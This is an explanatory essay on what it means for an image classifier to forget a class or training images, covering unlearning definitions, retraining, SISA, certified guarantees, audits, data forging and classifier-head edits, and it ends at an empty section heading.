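# What It Means for a Neural Network to Have Forgotten a Class

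## What it could mean to forget a class

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch. That something may be a few training examples, such as one person's photographs, or a whole category, such as airplanes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), an early paper on unlearning in neural networks, introduces the problem with a program that reads handwritten digits. The program gives each image ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and answers with the digit that scores highest. If someone removes the score for 9, the program can no longer answer "9", but Golatkar and colleagues point out that it may still contain information about 9s and merely suppress it in the output.

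With the score for 9 removed, the program picks the highest of the nine remaining scores. For an image of a 9, that will often be the score for 4 or 7, which look similar, so its answers would probably be far from random. But a program that had never seen a 9 would probably make the same mistakes, so finding out whether this one has forgotten the class requires examining its internal workings as well as its wrong answers.

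### Inside a classifier

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image enters as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It then passes through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, using weights that training has adjusted. The list that comes out just before the final layer is the feature vector, written φ(x) for an image x. The final layer, called the head, turns the feature vector into scores:

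f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one extra number per class. To get the score for class k, the head multiplies each entry of φ(x) by the matching weight in row k, adds up the products, and adds the k-th entry of b. The earlier layers, which compute φ, do the harder part, because a weighted sum can pick out a class only if those layers have given its images feature vectors unlike those of other classes.

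Removing 9 from the list means deleting one row of W and one entry of b. In ResNet-18, which researchers often use for experiments like these, the feature vector has 512 entries, so the edit removes 513 numbers out of roughly 11 million. It doesn't change φ, so a picture of a 9 still produces the same 512 numbers. Golatkar and colleagues call this method "Hiding" and use it as a baseline for their own.

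Most experiments on forgetting a class use photographs instead of digits. Many use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Suppose a network trained on all ten classes must forget "airplane".

The forget set is then the 5,000 airplane images in the training data, and the retain set is the other 45,000 images. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the airplane images cannot have influenced its weights, researchers usually define successful unlearning as producing a model close to the retrained one. The literature often calls retraining the "gold standard". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) deliberately keep the quotation marks in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What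 You Think*, because retraining removes only information that someone can identify in the training data, and the model may still learn the same information from the retain set.

### What the usual measurements can detect

The simplest measurements are forget accuracy, the share of correct answers on the forgotten class or examples, and retain accuracy, the share of correct answers on everything else. A good result for forgetting "airplane" seems to be zero forget accuracy with no loss of retain accuracy.

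Deleting one row of the head, a method called Hiding, achieves this. Golatkar and colleagues took a small network trained first on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, and then on CIFAR-10, and compared several ways of removing a whole CIFAR-10 class with retraining. Both Hiding and retraining produced networks that got every image in the forget set wrong and every image in the retain set right. Test error was 21.1% for the retrained models and 21.0% for Hiding, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both figures are higher than the original network's 14.4% because a tenth of the test images now belong to a class that the network never names. Measured by error on the forget, retain and test sets, Hiding does as well as training a new network, though it takes only a moment and changes none of the earlier layers.

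A linear probe tests what information the feature vectors φ(x) carry. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled images through it, and trains a new linear classifier on the resulting feature vectors to separate, say, airplanes from everything else. If half of the images show airplanes, guessing gets 50%, so a probe that does much better shows that φ(x) still contains the distinction in a form that one weighted sum can extract. Since the head is also a set of weighted sums, a successful probe is in effect a replacement for the deleted row. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a more complicated classifier might still extract it.

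Membership inference tests whether a given image was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on, so an attacker who sees unusually high confidence can guess that an image was used in training. In the experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, the original network was as confident about the images in the forget set as about the rest of its training data, while a network retrained without those images was less confident about them. But a membership test doesn't measure whether the network can recognise airplanes in general, so a network could pass it perfectly and still identify every airplane it is shown.

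### A person's photographs and an operator's category

For some requests that outcome is right. Suppose a photographer took a hundred of the 5,000 airplane images and wants them out of the training data. Nobody has asked the network to stop recognising airplanes. Golatkar and colleagues tested a similar case on CIFAR-10, with a hundred images from one class as the forget set. Models retrained without those images got 19.3% of them wrong. The models had learned the class from the remaining images, so they named about four in five correctly. The photographer should therefore hope for a forget accuracy of around 80%. A forget accuracy of zero would mean that somebody had tampered with the network's answers on those images.

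If the company running the network wants it to stop recognising airplanes, an accuracy of 80% on airplane pictures is a failure, whether or not those pictures were in the training data.

Requests like the photographer's started the field, and they come from privacy law. Article 17, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them on certain grounds. Researchers have often taken this to cover models trained on the data too, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as "still very much up for debate". Hamburg's data protection authority rejected it for language models, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that they store only fragments of words and statistical relations between them, and so contain no personal data to erase. Five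 months later, the European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous.

Even where the right applies to the model, it is unclear what the organisation must do. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct conflict between some legal scholars and the French regulator, CNIL. The scholars hold that a person can demand full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) says that retraining is the most effective remedy, but that an organisation may in principle refuse a request if the cost is disproportionate. In that case it recommends filtering the system's outputs. A filter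 leaves the data in the model and stops some of it from coming out, so it is much closer to striking 9 off the list than to retraining.

Requests like the company's arise for other reasons. Bogen and colleagues describe proposals to use unlearning against copyright infringement, for instance so that an image generator no longer draws Spiderman, and against dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. In these cases nobody can provide a complete list of the examples to delete, because the operator objects to a general pattern that the model has learned across many examples. It is unclear, for example, whether the list for Spiderman should include photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Bogen and colleagues conclude that deleting training data cannot target such a concept at all. Deletion removes particular items, and a model can often put the concept together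 from what is left.

The two kinds of request pick out the same images when each class is one person, as in the collection of celebrity faces that Golatkar and colleagues used alongside CIFAR-10. Someone who wants to be removed from that face recogniser wants their photographs deleted, and presumably also wants the system to stop recognising them. Both requests concern every image with their label. It is therefore natural to treat forgetting a person's class as a larger case of deleting examples, but much less natural to treat forgetting airplanes that way.

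### Three definitions, applied to "airplane"

Instance-level forgetting removes the influence of particular training examples, leaving the network indistinguishable from one trained without them. For "airplane", the examples are the 5,000 images in the forget set, and the comparison is with a network trained on the other 45,000. This retrained model would not answer "airplane", because none of its training images had that label, so the unlearned network must not either. The unlearned network must also match the retrained model in every other observable respect, including its confidence about the deleted images and its mistakes on new ones. If the retrained model usually mistakes airplanes for birds or ships, the unlearned network should too. Its feature vectors may still separate airplanes from the other classes if the retrained model's do.

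Output-level forgetting is much easier to achieve, because it requires only that the network stop giving the forgotten class as its answer, whatever it still represents inside. Deleting the airplane row of W is enough, as is filtering out the word "airplane" before it reaches the user. This may be all a company needs if people can only send in pictures and read the answers, and its sole concern is that its product should not label airplanes. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone with some labelled airplane pictures can train a new row and attach it. Golatkar and colleagues set their own standard for this harder situation, in which an attacker holds the weights and can compute anything from them.

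Concept-level forgetting means that the network's representations no longer distinguish the concept from others. For "airplane", a probe trained on the feature vectors should do no better than guessing at separating airplanes from the other nine classes. This has to hold for new airplane pictures as well as the 5,000 in the forget set, because the concept covers more than the training images. If the network were altered to produce a feature vector of 512 zeros for every airplane, all detail about the airplanes would be gone, but the network would fail the test completely because a probe could identify each airplane by its zeros. To pass, the network has to mix the feature vectors of airplanes with those of birds, ships and trucks so thoroughly that a probe can't separate them. Even then, an earlier layer might still separate the airplanes, and somebody with the weights could probe that layer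 instead.

A network can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. Hiding produces output-level forgetting but leaves the feature vectors unchanged. A network whose feature vectors no longer distinguish airplanes could in principle still respond to some of the original 5,000 images in a way that reveals they were in the training data. The retrained model meets the instance-level definition by construction, but it may still compute features that separate airplanes from everything else, because it has learned about wings from birds and hulls from ships.

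That last possibility makes "class unlearning" an ambiguous name. A request to forget airplanes refers to a concept, but the task is usually defined by a label, as removing the influence of a forget set that contains every training example labelled "airplane". Golatkar and colleagues treat deleting the examples and forgetting the class as one task when they write that they are especially interested in a forget set made up of all the data with a given label, and add in brackets that "we want to completely forget about a class". On the usual definition, an unlearned network that sorts airplanes from the other nine classes almost without error can still count as a success, provided that a network trained without the airplane images would sort them just as well.

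## Deleting individual training images

For a simple enough model, forgetting one item takes a line of arithmetic. Suppose the model is just the mean of its training data, and the data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The mean is 10. To forget the 30, multiply the mean by five to recover the total, subtract 30, and divide by the four numbers that remain:

(5 · 10 − 30) / 4 = 5

Starting over with 2, 4, 6 and 8 also gives 5, so the deletion is exact. Each number adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other numbers or when it is added, so subtracting 30 removes its entire effect.

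This kind of subtraction isn't possible with a deep network, so it can't help the photographer who wants a hundred airplane pictures removed from a classifier's training data.

### Why a network has no total to subtract from

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program starts from random weights and picks a small random batch of images. For each image it computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

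new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The program takes thousands of these steps, making many passes through the whole training set.

The gradients at each step depend on the weights left by the step before. If one of the photographer's pictures is in the batch at step 100, it shifts the weights slightly. At step 101, the program uses those shifted weights to compute gradients for different pictures, so the photographer's picture affects every later step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called amnesiac machine learning, which stores the updates that each piece of data caused and later subtracts them from the final weights. This removes the picture's direct contribution but not its effect on later updates.

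Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues list further obstacles in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Random batches and parallel hardware can make the same data give different weights on different runs, and many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. No efficient method measures how much one image changed the weights of a deep network. They argue that the most convincing remedy is to retrain from scratch without the image, unless somebody saved a copy of the network from before it was trained on that image.

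### Retraining only part of the system

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) organises training in advance so that each deletion requires retraining only a small part of the model. For example, it could split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random into 20 shards of 2,500 and train a separate network on each shard alone. The 20 networks then vote on each new image. When someone withdraws a picture, only the network trained on its shard needs retraining, on the remaining 2,499 images, so a single request takes about a twentieth of the compute of a full retraining.

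Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining further. The training program starts with one small slice, saves the weights, adds the next slice, saves again, and so on. If the withdrawn picture is in slice 30, retraining can start from the weights saved after slice 29. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for the best case gives a 510-fold speed-up for one request.

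Measured speed-ups were far smaller, partly because requests rarely come one at a time. Using 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. A batch of eight random requests affects between six and seven of the 20 shards on average, so sharding alone saves only about two thirds of the work. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which is much harder and has 1,000 classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each network had too little data to learn from. Starting every network from one already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee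 then doesn't cover the data used to train that earlier network.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that SISA's exact guarantee also requires people to choose their deletion requests without regard to the models already published. If they look at the published models before deciding what to withdraw, their choices can carry information about the deleted data, and the method needs modification.

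### Equality with retraining, exact and approximate

Forgetting the 30 was exact because two calculations gave the same number. With networks, two retraining runs on the same data give different weights, so "the same as a retrained model" can't mean the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues compare distributions instead. Training on everything and then unlearning a picture, many thousands of times with fresh randomness, would produce one collection of networks. Training without the picture many thousands of times would produce a second. Unlearning is exact if any given kind of network turns up equally often in both collections. SISA meets this definition by construction. Bogen and colleagues avoid the usual name, "exact unlearning", because readers may think it means that a method can perfectly unlearn anything.

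Most faster methods aim for something weaker. Write U for the unlearned network, R for the retrained one, and T for any set of possible networks, such as "all those that label this picture an airplane". Then U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every T,

P[U in T] ≤ e^ε · P[R in T] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. With ε and δ both zero, this is exact equality. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 20% chance after retraining must have a chance between about 18.1% and 22.1% after unlearning. The δ allows a small additional gap on top of that factor. Because T can be any set at all, the condition limits every test that anyone might run on the network.

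The inequality comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from personal data. There it compares a model trained with one person's record to a model trained without it, and it has to hold for everyone in the dataset from the start. Unlearning needs it only after a deletion request, and only for the data in that request. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because each example may keep some influence when ε is above zero, and the model could learn nothing from its data if ε were zero. They object similarly to approximate unlearning, which also leaves a small influence and masks it with random noise.

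A method with a proof of this property is called certified. Most such proofs assume that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points, but the loss of a deep network isn't. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of certified methods that don't need this assumption, and they compared two of these with popular methods that have no proof. Their audit adds a random half of a pool of candidate batches to the training data, runs training and then unlearning, and guesses from the resulting network which half was added. After perfect unlearning, the guesses should be no better than chance. The further they rise above chance over repeated runs, the higher the lower bound on ε.

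These lower bounds on ε were very small for the certified methods but often exceeded 50 for several uncertified ones, including gradient ascent on the forget set and fine-tuning on the retain set. Since e^50 is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, a guarantee with ε = 50 rules out practically nothing. The audit can show that a method fails to meet a given ε, but it can't show that a method succeeds, because a weak auditor can also produce a low bound.

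### Every readout at once

Golatkar and colleagues state their definition in terms of what an attacker could compute. They call any quantity computed from a network's weights w a readout function. Its error on the forget set is one, its confidence about a particular picture is another, and so is the time it takes to relearn the deleted images. Write r for the readout, D for all the training data and D_r for the retain set. A scrubbing function S, which alters the weights in order to forget, is optimal for r under their Definition 1 if

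KL( P(r(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(r(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. The left distribution describes what the attacker reads from a network that was trained on all the data and then scrubbed. The right distribution describes the same readout from a network that was trained only on the retain set and then modified by a second function, S₀. In the simplest case S₀ does nothing, so the comparison is with plain retraining. S₀ may not use the forget set, because it could then train a new network on all the data, and the original network would match that perfectly with nothing forgotten.

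Checking readouts one by one would never end, because an attacker can always invent another. Their Lemma 1 removes the need:

KL( P(r(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(r(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) )

The right-hand side compares the two distributions of weights. Computing something from the weights can lose information but can't create any, so the distributions of any readout are at least as close as those of the weights. The same bound therefore applies to accuracy, linear probes and membership attacks.

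Setting every weight to the same constant would also satisfy the definition, since the network would then contain no information about any training image. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the divergence together with the loss on the retain set. In practice, they could not show that the remaining information was close to zero. For a hundred CIFAR-10 images, the better of their two methods gave an upper bound of 21,600 nats on the information left in the weights. That is about 31,000 bits, more than one uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up. The true amount may be much lower.

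The definition also requires a network to forget only the information that the retain set doesn't already imply. Golatkar and colleagues point out that anyone can infer some things about a forget set without seeing it. If the training data are faces, for example, the deleted pictures probably show two eyes. After the photographer's hundred pictures are deleted, 4,900 other airplane pictures remain in the training data, and the network can learn from them nearly everything that the hundred could have taught it about wings and tails. A network that has perfectly forgotten the hundred pictures should still know all that.

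### What happens to accuracy

*MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with measurements from a ResNet-18, using 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images as the forget set. The experiment compared the original network, a retrained one and several unlearning methods, including MeGU itself, which fine-tunes the network on altered copies of the images with new labels. It also included a membership-inference attack, which scores higher when it more readily classifies the 100 images as training data.

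| Network | Accuracy on the 100 images (%) | Membership-attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.03 | 76.53 |
| Retrained without them | 94.40 | 74.42 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 88.77 | 71.70 |
| SSD (dampens weights important to the forget set) | 95.88 | 76.50 |
| MeGU | 85.59 | 34.04 |
| Amnesiac | 55.35 | 17.89 |

Retraining changed the accuracy by only 0.37 points. Such a small difference between runs means little here, since the retrained network was nearly three points worse on the retain set. As in the photographer's case, the network had learned enough from the remaining images to recognise the deleted ones. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) saw the same result on a larger scale in *CoUn*. After they deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the new network still labelled 97.42% of the deleted trucks "truck" and nearly half of the rest "automobile".

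By this standard Amnesiac's 55.35% is a failure, even though it looks like the most thorough forgetting in the table. Khalil and colleagues describe Amnesiac as a method that trains on the deleted images with random labels, while Thudi and colleagues describe a version under the same name that uses stored updates. Training on random labels would explain the result, because it teaches the network wrong answers for these particular images, which a network that had never seen them would not have learned.

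Membership inference can detect effects of training that accuracy misses, because training on a picture can make a network more confident about it even if the network would have classified it correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues treat a lower score as better, since it means less success for an attacker. But under every definition based on retraining, the score should match the retrained model's 74.42, so 17.89 is far too low. If a network is strangely unsure about only a few pictures, that is a good clue that they were deleted. Golatkar and colleagues found this with random labels and call it the Streisand effect, a term for when an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

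In the table, the original network, which has forgotten nothing, is closer to the retrained network in accuracy than any of the unlearning methods are. In membership score, it is within a few hundredths of a point of the best method. The attack gives 74.42 to the retrained network, which never saw the deleted pictures, so the score must largely reflect the confidence that any good classifier has about ordinary images. Tests like these can detect a method that damages the network, but a company that ignored the deletion request would pass both.

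### Ordinary pictures and memorised ones

Randomly chosen pictures make an easy test, because most are ordinary. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a network depends on one example for its answer to that same example. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and the example with image x_i and label y_i, they define memorisation as

mem(A, S, i) = P[the network answers y_i for x_i, trained on S] − P[the same, trained on S without example i]

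Suppose a network labels a plain side view of an airliner correctly 99% of the time when the picture is in the training set and 97% of the time when it isn't. The picture's memorisation score is the difference, 0.02. For an odd picture, perhaps a seaplane seen from below, accuracy might drop from 100% to 10%, giving a score of 0.90. Correctly deleting the seaplane picture should therefore greatly reduce accuracy on it, because the network rarely labels it correctly without having trained on it.

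Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. Computing the scores directly would have taken millions of training runs. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. These images were a mixture of unusual examples and mislabelled ones. Removing them lowered accuracy on test images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random, so much of what the network had memorised was helping it classify new images.

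Deleting a memorised image can also change the answers to other images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images whose accuracy depended noticeably on memorised training images of the same class, and 1,298 of them depended on only one such image. In most of the pairs they looked at, the training and test images were visibly alike. An unlearning method that adjusts only the answer to the deleted image would miss these other changes.

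Editing the final layer would probably also leave most of the memorisation in place. When Feldman and Zhang trained the earlier layers on all the data, froze them, and retrained only the final layer on different subsets, their method no longer found the memorised examples. They conclude that memorisation happens mostly in the deeper representation, not in the final layer.

The memorisation score measures the effect of removing one picture at a time. If the photographer's hundred pictures all show the same rare seaplane, each could score close to zero because the network can still learn the seaplane from the other 99. Deleting all hundred together might nevertheless leave the network unable to recognise it.

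### Requiring a wrong answer

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Unlearn*, do not accept retraining as the goal and instead require that the network misclassify every deleted image. A retrained model usually does not meet this requirement, so their name for it, instance-wise unlearning, is easily confused with instance-level forgetting. In their comparison with earlier work, the other methods aim to "undo" the effect of the data, while theirs aims to "misclassify" it. They consider this the stronger goal because a network that has only undone its training on an image can still recover information about it from similar images.

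The method reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the deleted images until the network misclassifies all of them. It needs only the trained network and those images, which helps a company that no longer has the rest of its training data. To preserve what else the network learned, the method also trains on slightly altered copies of the deleted images, which the original network assigns to other classes, and discourages changes to weights that mattered little for the deleted images.

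Even the best version of the method still reduced test accuracy considerably. When it was used to forget 16 CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified all 16, but its accuracy on test images fell from 92.59% to 79.65%. With 256 images to forget, it fell to 45.44%. Part of the difficulty is that the network has to classify one airplane as a frog while still recognising thousands of airplanes that look almost the same, with nothing in the images to justify the exception.

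The definition also has a problem as a privacy measure. Cha and colleagues looked for a pattern in the wrong answers that might reveal which images had been deleted, and found none. But an attacker may not need to know which wrong label to expect. If a network misclassifies an ordinary picture but classifies very similar ones correctly, the mistake suggests that somebody asked for the picture's removal.

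Misclassification makes more sense as a definition of forgetting when an operator needs the network to give a different answer for particular images. It is then output-level forgetting applied to single images. Cha and colleagues have a second version that moves each image to a chosen new label, and they used it to correct photographs that a standard ImageNet network misclassifies with high confidence. Retraining without such a photograph would not help, because the network never trained on it. The photographer, who withdrew permission to use some pictures but does not object to the label "airplane", needs the definition based on retraining.

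### Can the weights show that a picture is gone?

Thudi and colleagues object that no set of weights can prove forgetting, because the same weights could have come from different data. For example, the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10, but so is the mean of 8 and 12. If forgetting the 30 means having a model that could be obtained without it, then a mean of 10 already meets that definition without being changed.

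They compare a network to a castle you built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. One friend wants a brick back, and another has lent you an identical brick that you haven't used. You could hand over the spare and leave the castle alone. If you paint well, you could even make a different brick look identical and claim that the friend's brick was never in the castle.

A company can keep its weights, go through its training log, and replace each batch containing the photographer's picture with a substitute. Thudi and colleagues call this "forging", and it works because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. If the gradients of single images vary around their mean with total variance σ², the average over a batch of b images has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch average lies ε or more from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²), where ε is a distance,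 not the privacy parameter. For large batches the averages lie close together, so some batch without the picture will produce almost the same step as the batch that contained it.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. They took training steps that had used a given image, sampled many alternative batches without it, and kept the batch whose step ended nearest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was around one millionth. Anyone checking a log has to tolerate small errors anyway, because repeating a computation on different hardware gives slightly different numbers. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a training log can establish forgetting. They consider forgetting a property of the procedure, and think an outsider can audit only the claim that the company ran a particular algorithm.

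One reply is that the better definitions don't rely on a single set of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues say that networks trained on different data may have the same weights, and they define forgetting by how often each outcome occurs. Retraining on 2, 4, 6 and 8 always gives 5, so a company that leaves the mean at 10 fails their definition, even though other data could have produced a 10. This matters to the person who supplied the 30, because anyone who knows the other four numbers can multiply 10 by five, subtract 20, and get 30.

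Thudi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that a company free to choose its batches could also reproduce the original distribution of networks while avoiding the deleted picture. But the company would have to select batches to imitate the old run, which ordinary retraining doesn't do, and they accept that ruling this out requires constraints on the training process. Their objection therefore defeats methods that offer closeness to one retrained network as proof, but not the distributional definitions. They also grant that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, provided someone verifies that the company used one.

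Other researchers doubt that forging works well enough to fool a careful checker. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors of existing attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a computation. The same paper reports an argument by Baluta and colleagues that a checker should tolerate no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic and an honest log should reproduce exactly. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition on the data, the chance of finding a forging example by random sampling is vanishingly small. The proof does not cover data engineered for forging, which a company might create to avoid a costly retraining.

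The photographer still can't check anything by looking at the weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" and instead tests the model's outputs for statistical independence. Passing the test implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense if the model also stays useful. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues keeps the comparison with retraining and examines the algorithm, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. The auditor must be able to run the company's training and unlearning procedures repeatedly on chosen data, and even then can't establish that the company used the same procedures on the model it sells.

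Cryptography might close that gap. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known forging strategies. Thudi and colleagues proposed this kind of verifiable computation in 2021. They expected forgeries and checks to keep improving in response to each other, unless someone found a way to train networks that made forging impossible.

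## Classifiers that stop naming a class but still represent it

Changing a single number can stop a classifier from naming airplanes. Suppose the network gives an airplane picture a score of 9.0 for "airplane", 4.0 for "bird", 3.5 for "ship" and less for everything else. Each score includes a bias, the class's entry in b, which the head adds regardless of the picture. Lowering the airplane bias by 20 reduces the airplane score to −11.0, so the network predicts "bird". The other nine scores and all 512 entries of the feature vector stay the same.

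Accuracy on the other classes does not fall. A bird picture that the network already labelled correctly still has "bird" as its highest score, and one that it used to mistake for an airplane may now be labelled correctly.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested this edit on a ResNet-18 and called it BiasShift. Subtracting 15 from the bias of one CIFAR-10 class lowered forget accuracy from 93.20% to 0.00% and raised retain accuracy from 95.53% to 96.14%. The edit took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took about 33 minutes and gave a slightly lower retain accuracy of 95.67%. BiasShift also reached zero forget accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with no loss of retain accuracy.

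The edit, like deleting a row of the head, passes the usual tests without changing any earlier layer. Zheng and colleagues use it to expose this weakness in the tests and don't recommend it for protecting privacy.

Anyone who has the weights can tell which class was removed by looking at the ten biases. In the original network, the bias of that class differed from the average of the other nine by about 0.03. After the edit, it was about 15 below that average. Raising it to the level of the others makes the network recognise the class almost as well as before.

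Retraining leaves a similar but much fainter mark. During training, the network converts its scores into probabilities, and the gradient for the bias of class k depends on p_k, the probability it gives to that class:

gradient for b_k = p_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and p_k otherwise

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so every image raises the bias of its own class and lowers all the others. If no training image has the label "airplane", the airplane bias can only go down. The steps shrink as the network gives "airplane" less probability, so the bias doesn't fall far. In the retrained network, it was only about 0.16 from the average of the other biases. Among the standard unlearning methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, the largest gap was about 0.64. They also propose two methods that keep the forgotten class's bias close to the others, but both freeze the layers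 that compute φ, so the feature vectors are the same as in the original network.

### Neural collapse and a reversed row

The weights in the airplane row can do the same job as the bias, which is easiest to see in a network that has trained for a long time. Once a network gets almost all of its training images right, its feature vectors tend to settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. The feature vectors of each class gather at one point, the class mean. The class means are all the same distance from their common centre, and their directions from it are as far apart as possible. Each row of the head points in the same direction as the mean of its class. The network's answer is then always the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector.

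With three classes, the pattern fits on a sheet of paper. The class means are three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

airplane = (1, 0), bird = (−1/2, √3/2), ship = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose the rows of the head equal these arrows and the biases are zero. The score for a class is then the cosine of the angle between its row and the feature vector, which is 1 for the picture's own class and −1/2 for the other two. Reversing the airplane row changes it to (−1, 0).

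| Picture | Airplane score before | Airplane score after | Bird score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bird | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Ship | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

For an image of an airplane, "airplane" now has the lowest score, so the network predicts either "bird" or "ship". Images of birds and ships still score highest for their own class. Forget accuracy is zero, retain accuracy is still 100%, and the feature vectors are unchanged.

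Setting the airplane row to zero wouldn't have worked, because each airplane would score 0 for "airplane", which is still higher than −1/2. Reversing the row does work, but it reduces the margin between a bird's score for "bird" and its next-highest score from 1.5 to 0.5. The network would label an image "airplane" if its feature vector pointed exactly between bird and ship. In a fully collapsed network no training image has such a feature vector, but in real networks the vectors scatter around their class means, so a few birds and ships might be close enough to that direction to be mislabeled.

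Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, prove that a common unlearning method leads to this arrangement. The method, NegGrad, keeps the loss low on the remaining classes while raising it on the forgotten one. Their Proposition 1 assumes a collapsed network and holds the class means μ fixed, so that only the head can change. If the forgotten class is k, the best head under those conditions has the rows

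w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k for the forgotten class

w_i ∝ αμ_i + βμ_k for each remaining class i

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten row points directly away from its class mean. Every other row still points mostly at its own mean, but it also turns slightly towards the forgotten class and so picks up some of the images that used to belong there. A corollary says that forget accuracy on the training images is then zero if the network answers with the row at the smallest angle to the feature vector. The reversed row is at 180 degrees, the largest angle possible, so another row always wins.

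The proposition shows that changing the head is enough, but it assumes that the features stay fixed. Gao and colleagues tested what happens in practice by measuring the distance between the directions of each row and its class mean, which is 0 when they match and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning a CIFAR-10 class with several methods, they found that the distance had grown for that class and barely changed for the others. They call this "feature-classifier misalignment".

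### Four methods that train a class away

Most unlearning methods train the whole network a little further on a new objective rather than editing the head by hand, so they could change the features too.

NegGrad+ mixes ordinary training steps on the retain set with reversed steps on the forget set. The reversed steps move up the loss gradient, which makes the network worse at classifying the forget images. The ordinary steps repair the resulting damage to its performance on the retain set.

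Random labelling gives each image to be forgotten a random wrong label and trains the network on it. One airplane might be labelled "frog" and another "truck". The network also trains on the retain set with its true labels, so it learns to misclassify airplanes as various other classes and classify the rest correctly.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, also trains on random labels but changes only some of the weights. To choose them, it first computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set. It then selects the weights with the largest gradients, for example the top half, on the assumption that they matter most to the forgotten class.

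SCRUB trains a copy of the network to reproduce the original's outputs on the retain set and to produce different outputs on the forget set.

All four objectives depend on the network's outputs, so the feature vector affects them only through the head's scores. A method can lower the airplane score by changing the features, the head, or both, and none of the objectives favours removing information about airplanes from the features.

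Gao and colleagues tested whether changing the head alone was enough by running the four methods with every other layer frozen. Each method still reached 0.00% forget accuracy when removing one CIFAR-10 class. Retain accuracy was 93.08% to 93.39%, compared with 91.37% to 93.19% when the methods could change the whole network. CIFAR-100 was slightly harder, and SCRUB left an average accuracy of 5.00% on the forgotten class. These head-only networks produce exactly the same feature vectors as the original network, so a linear probe must do equally well on them.

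### Training a new head

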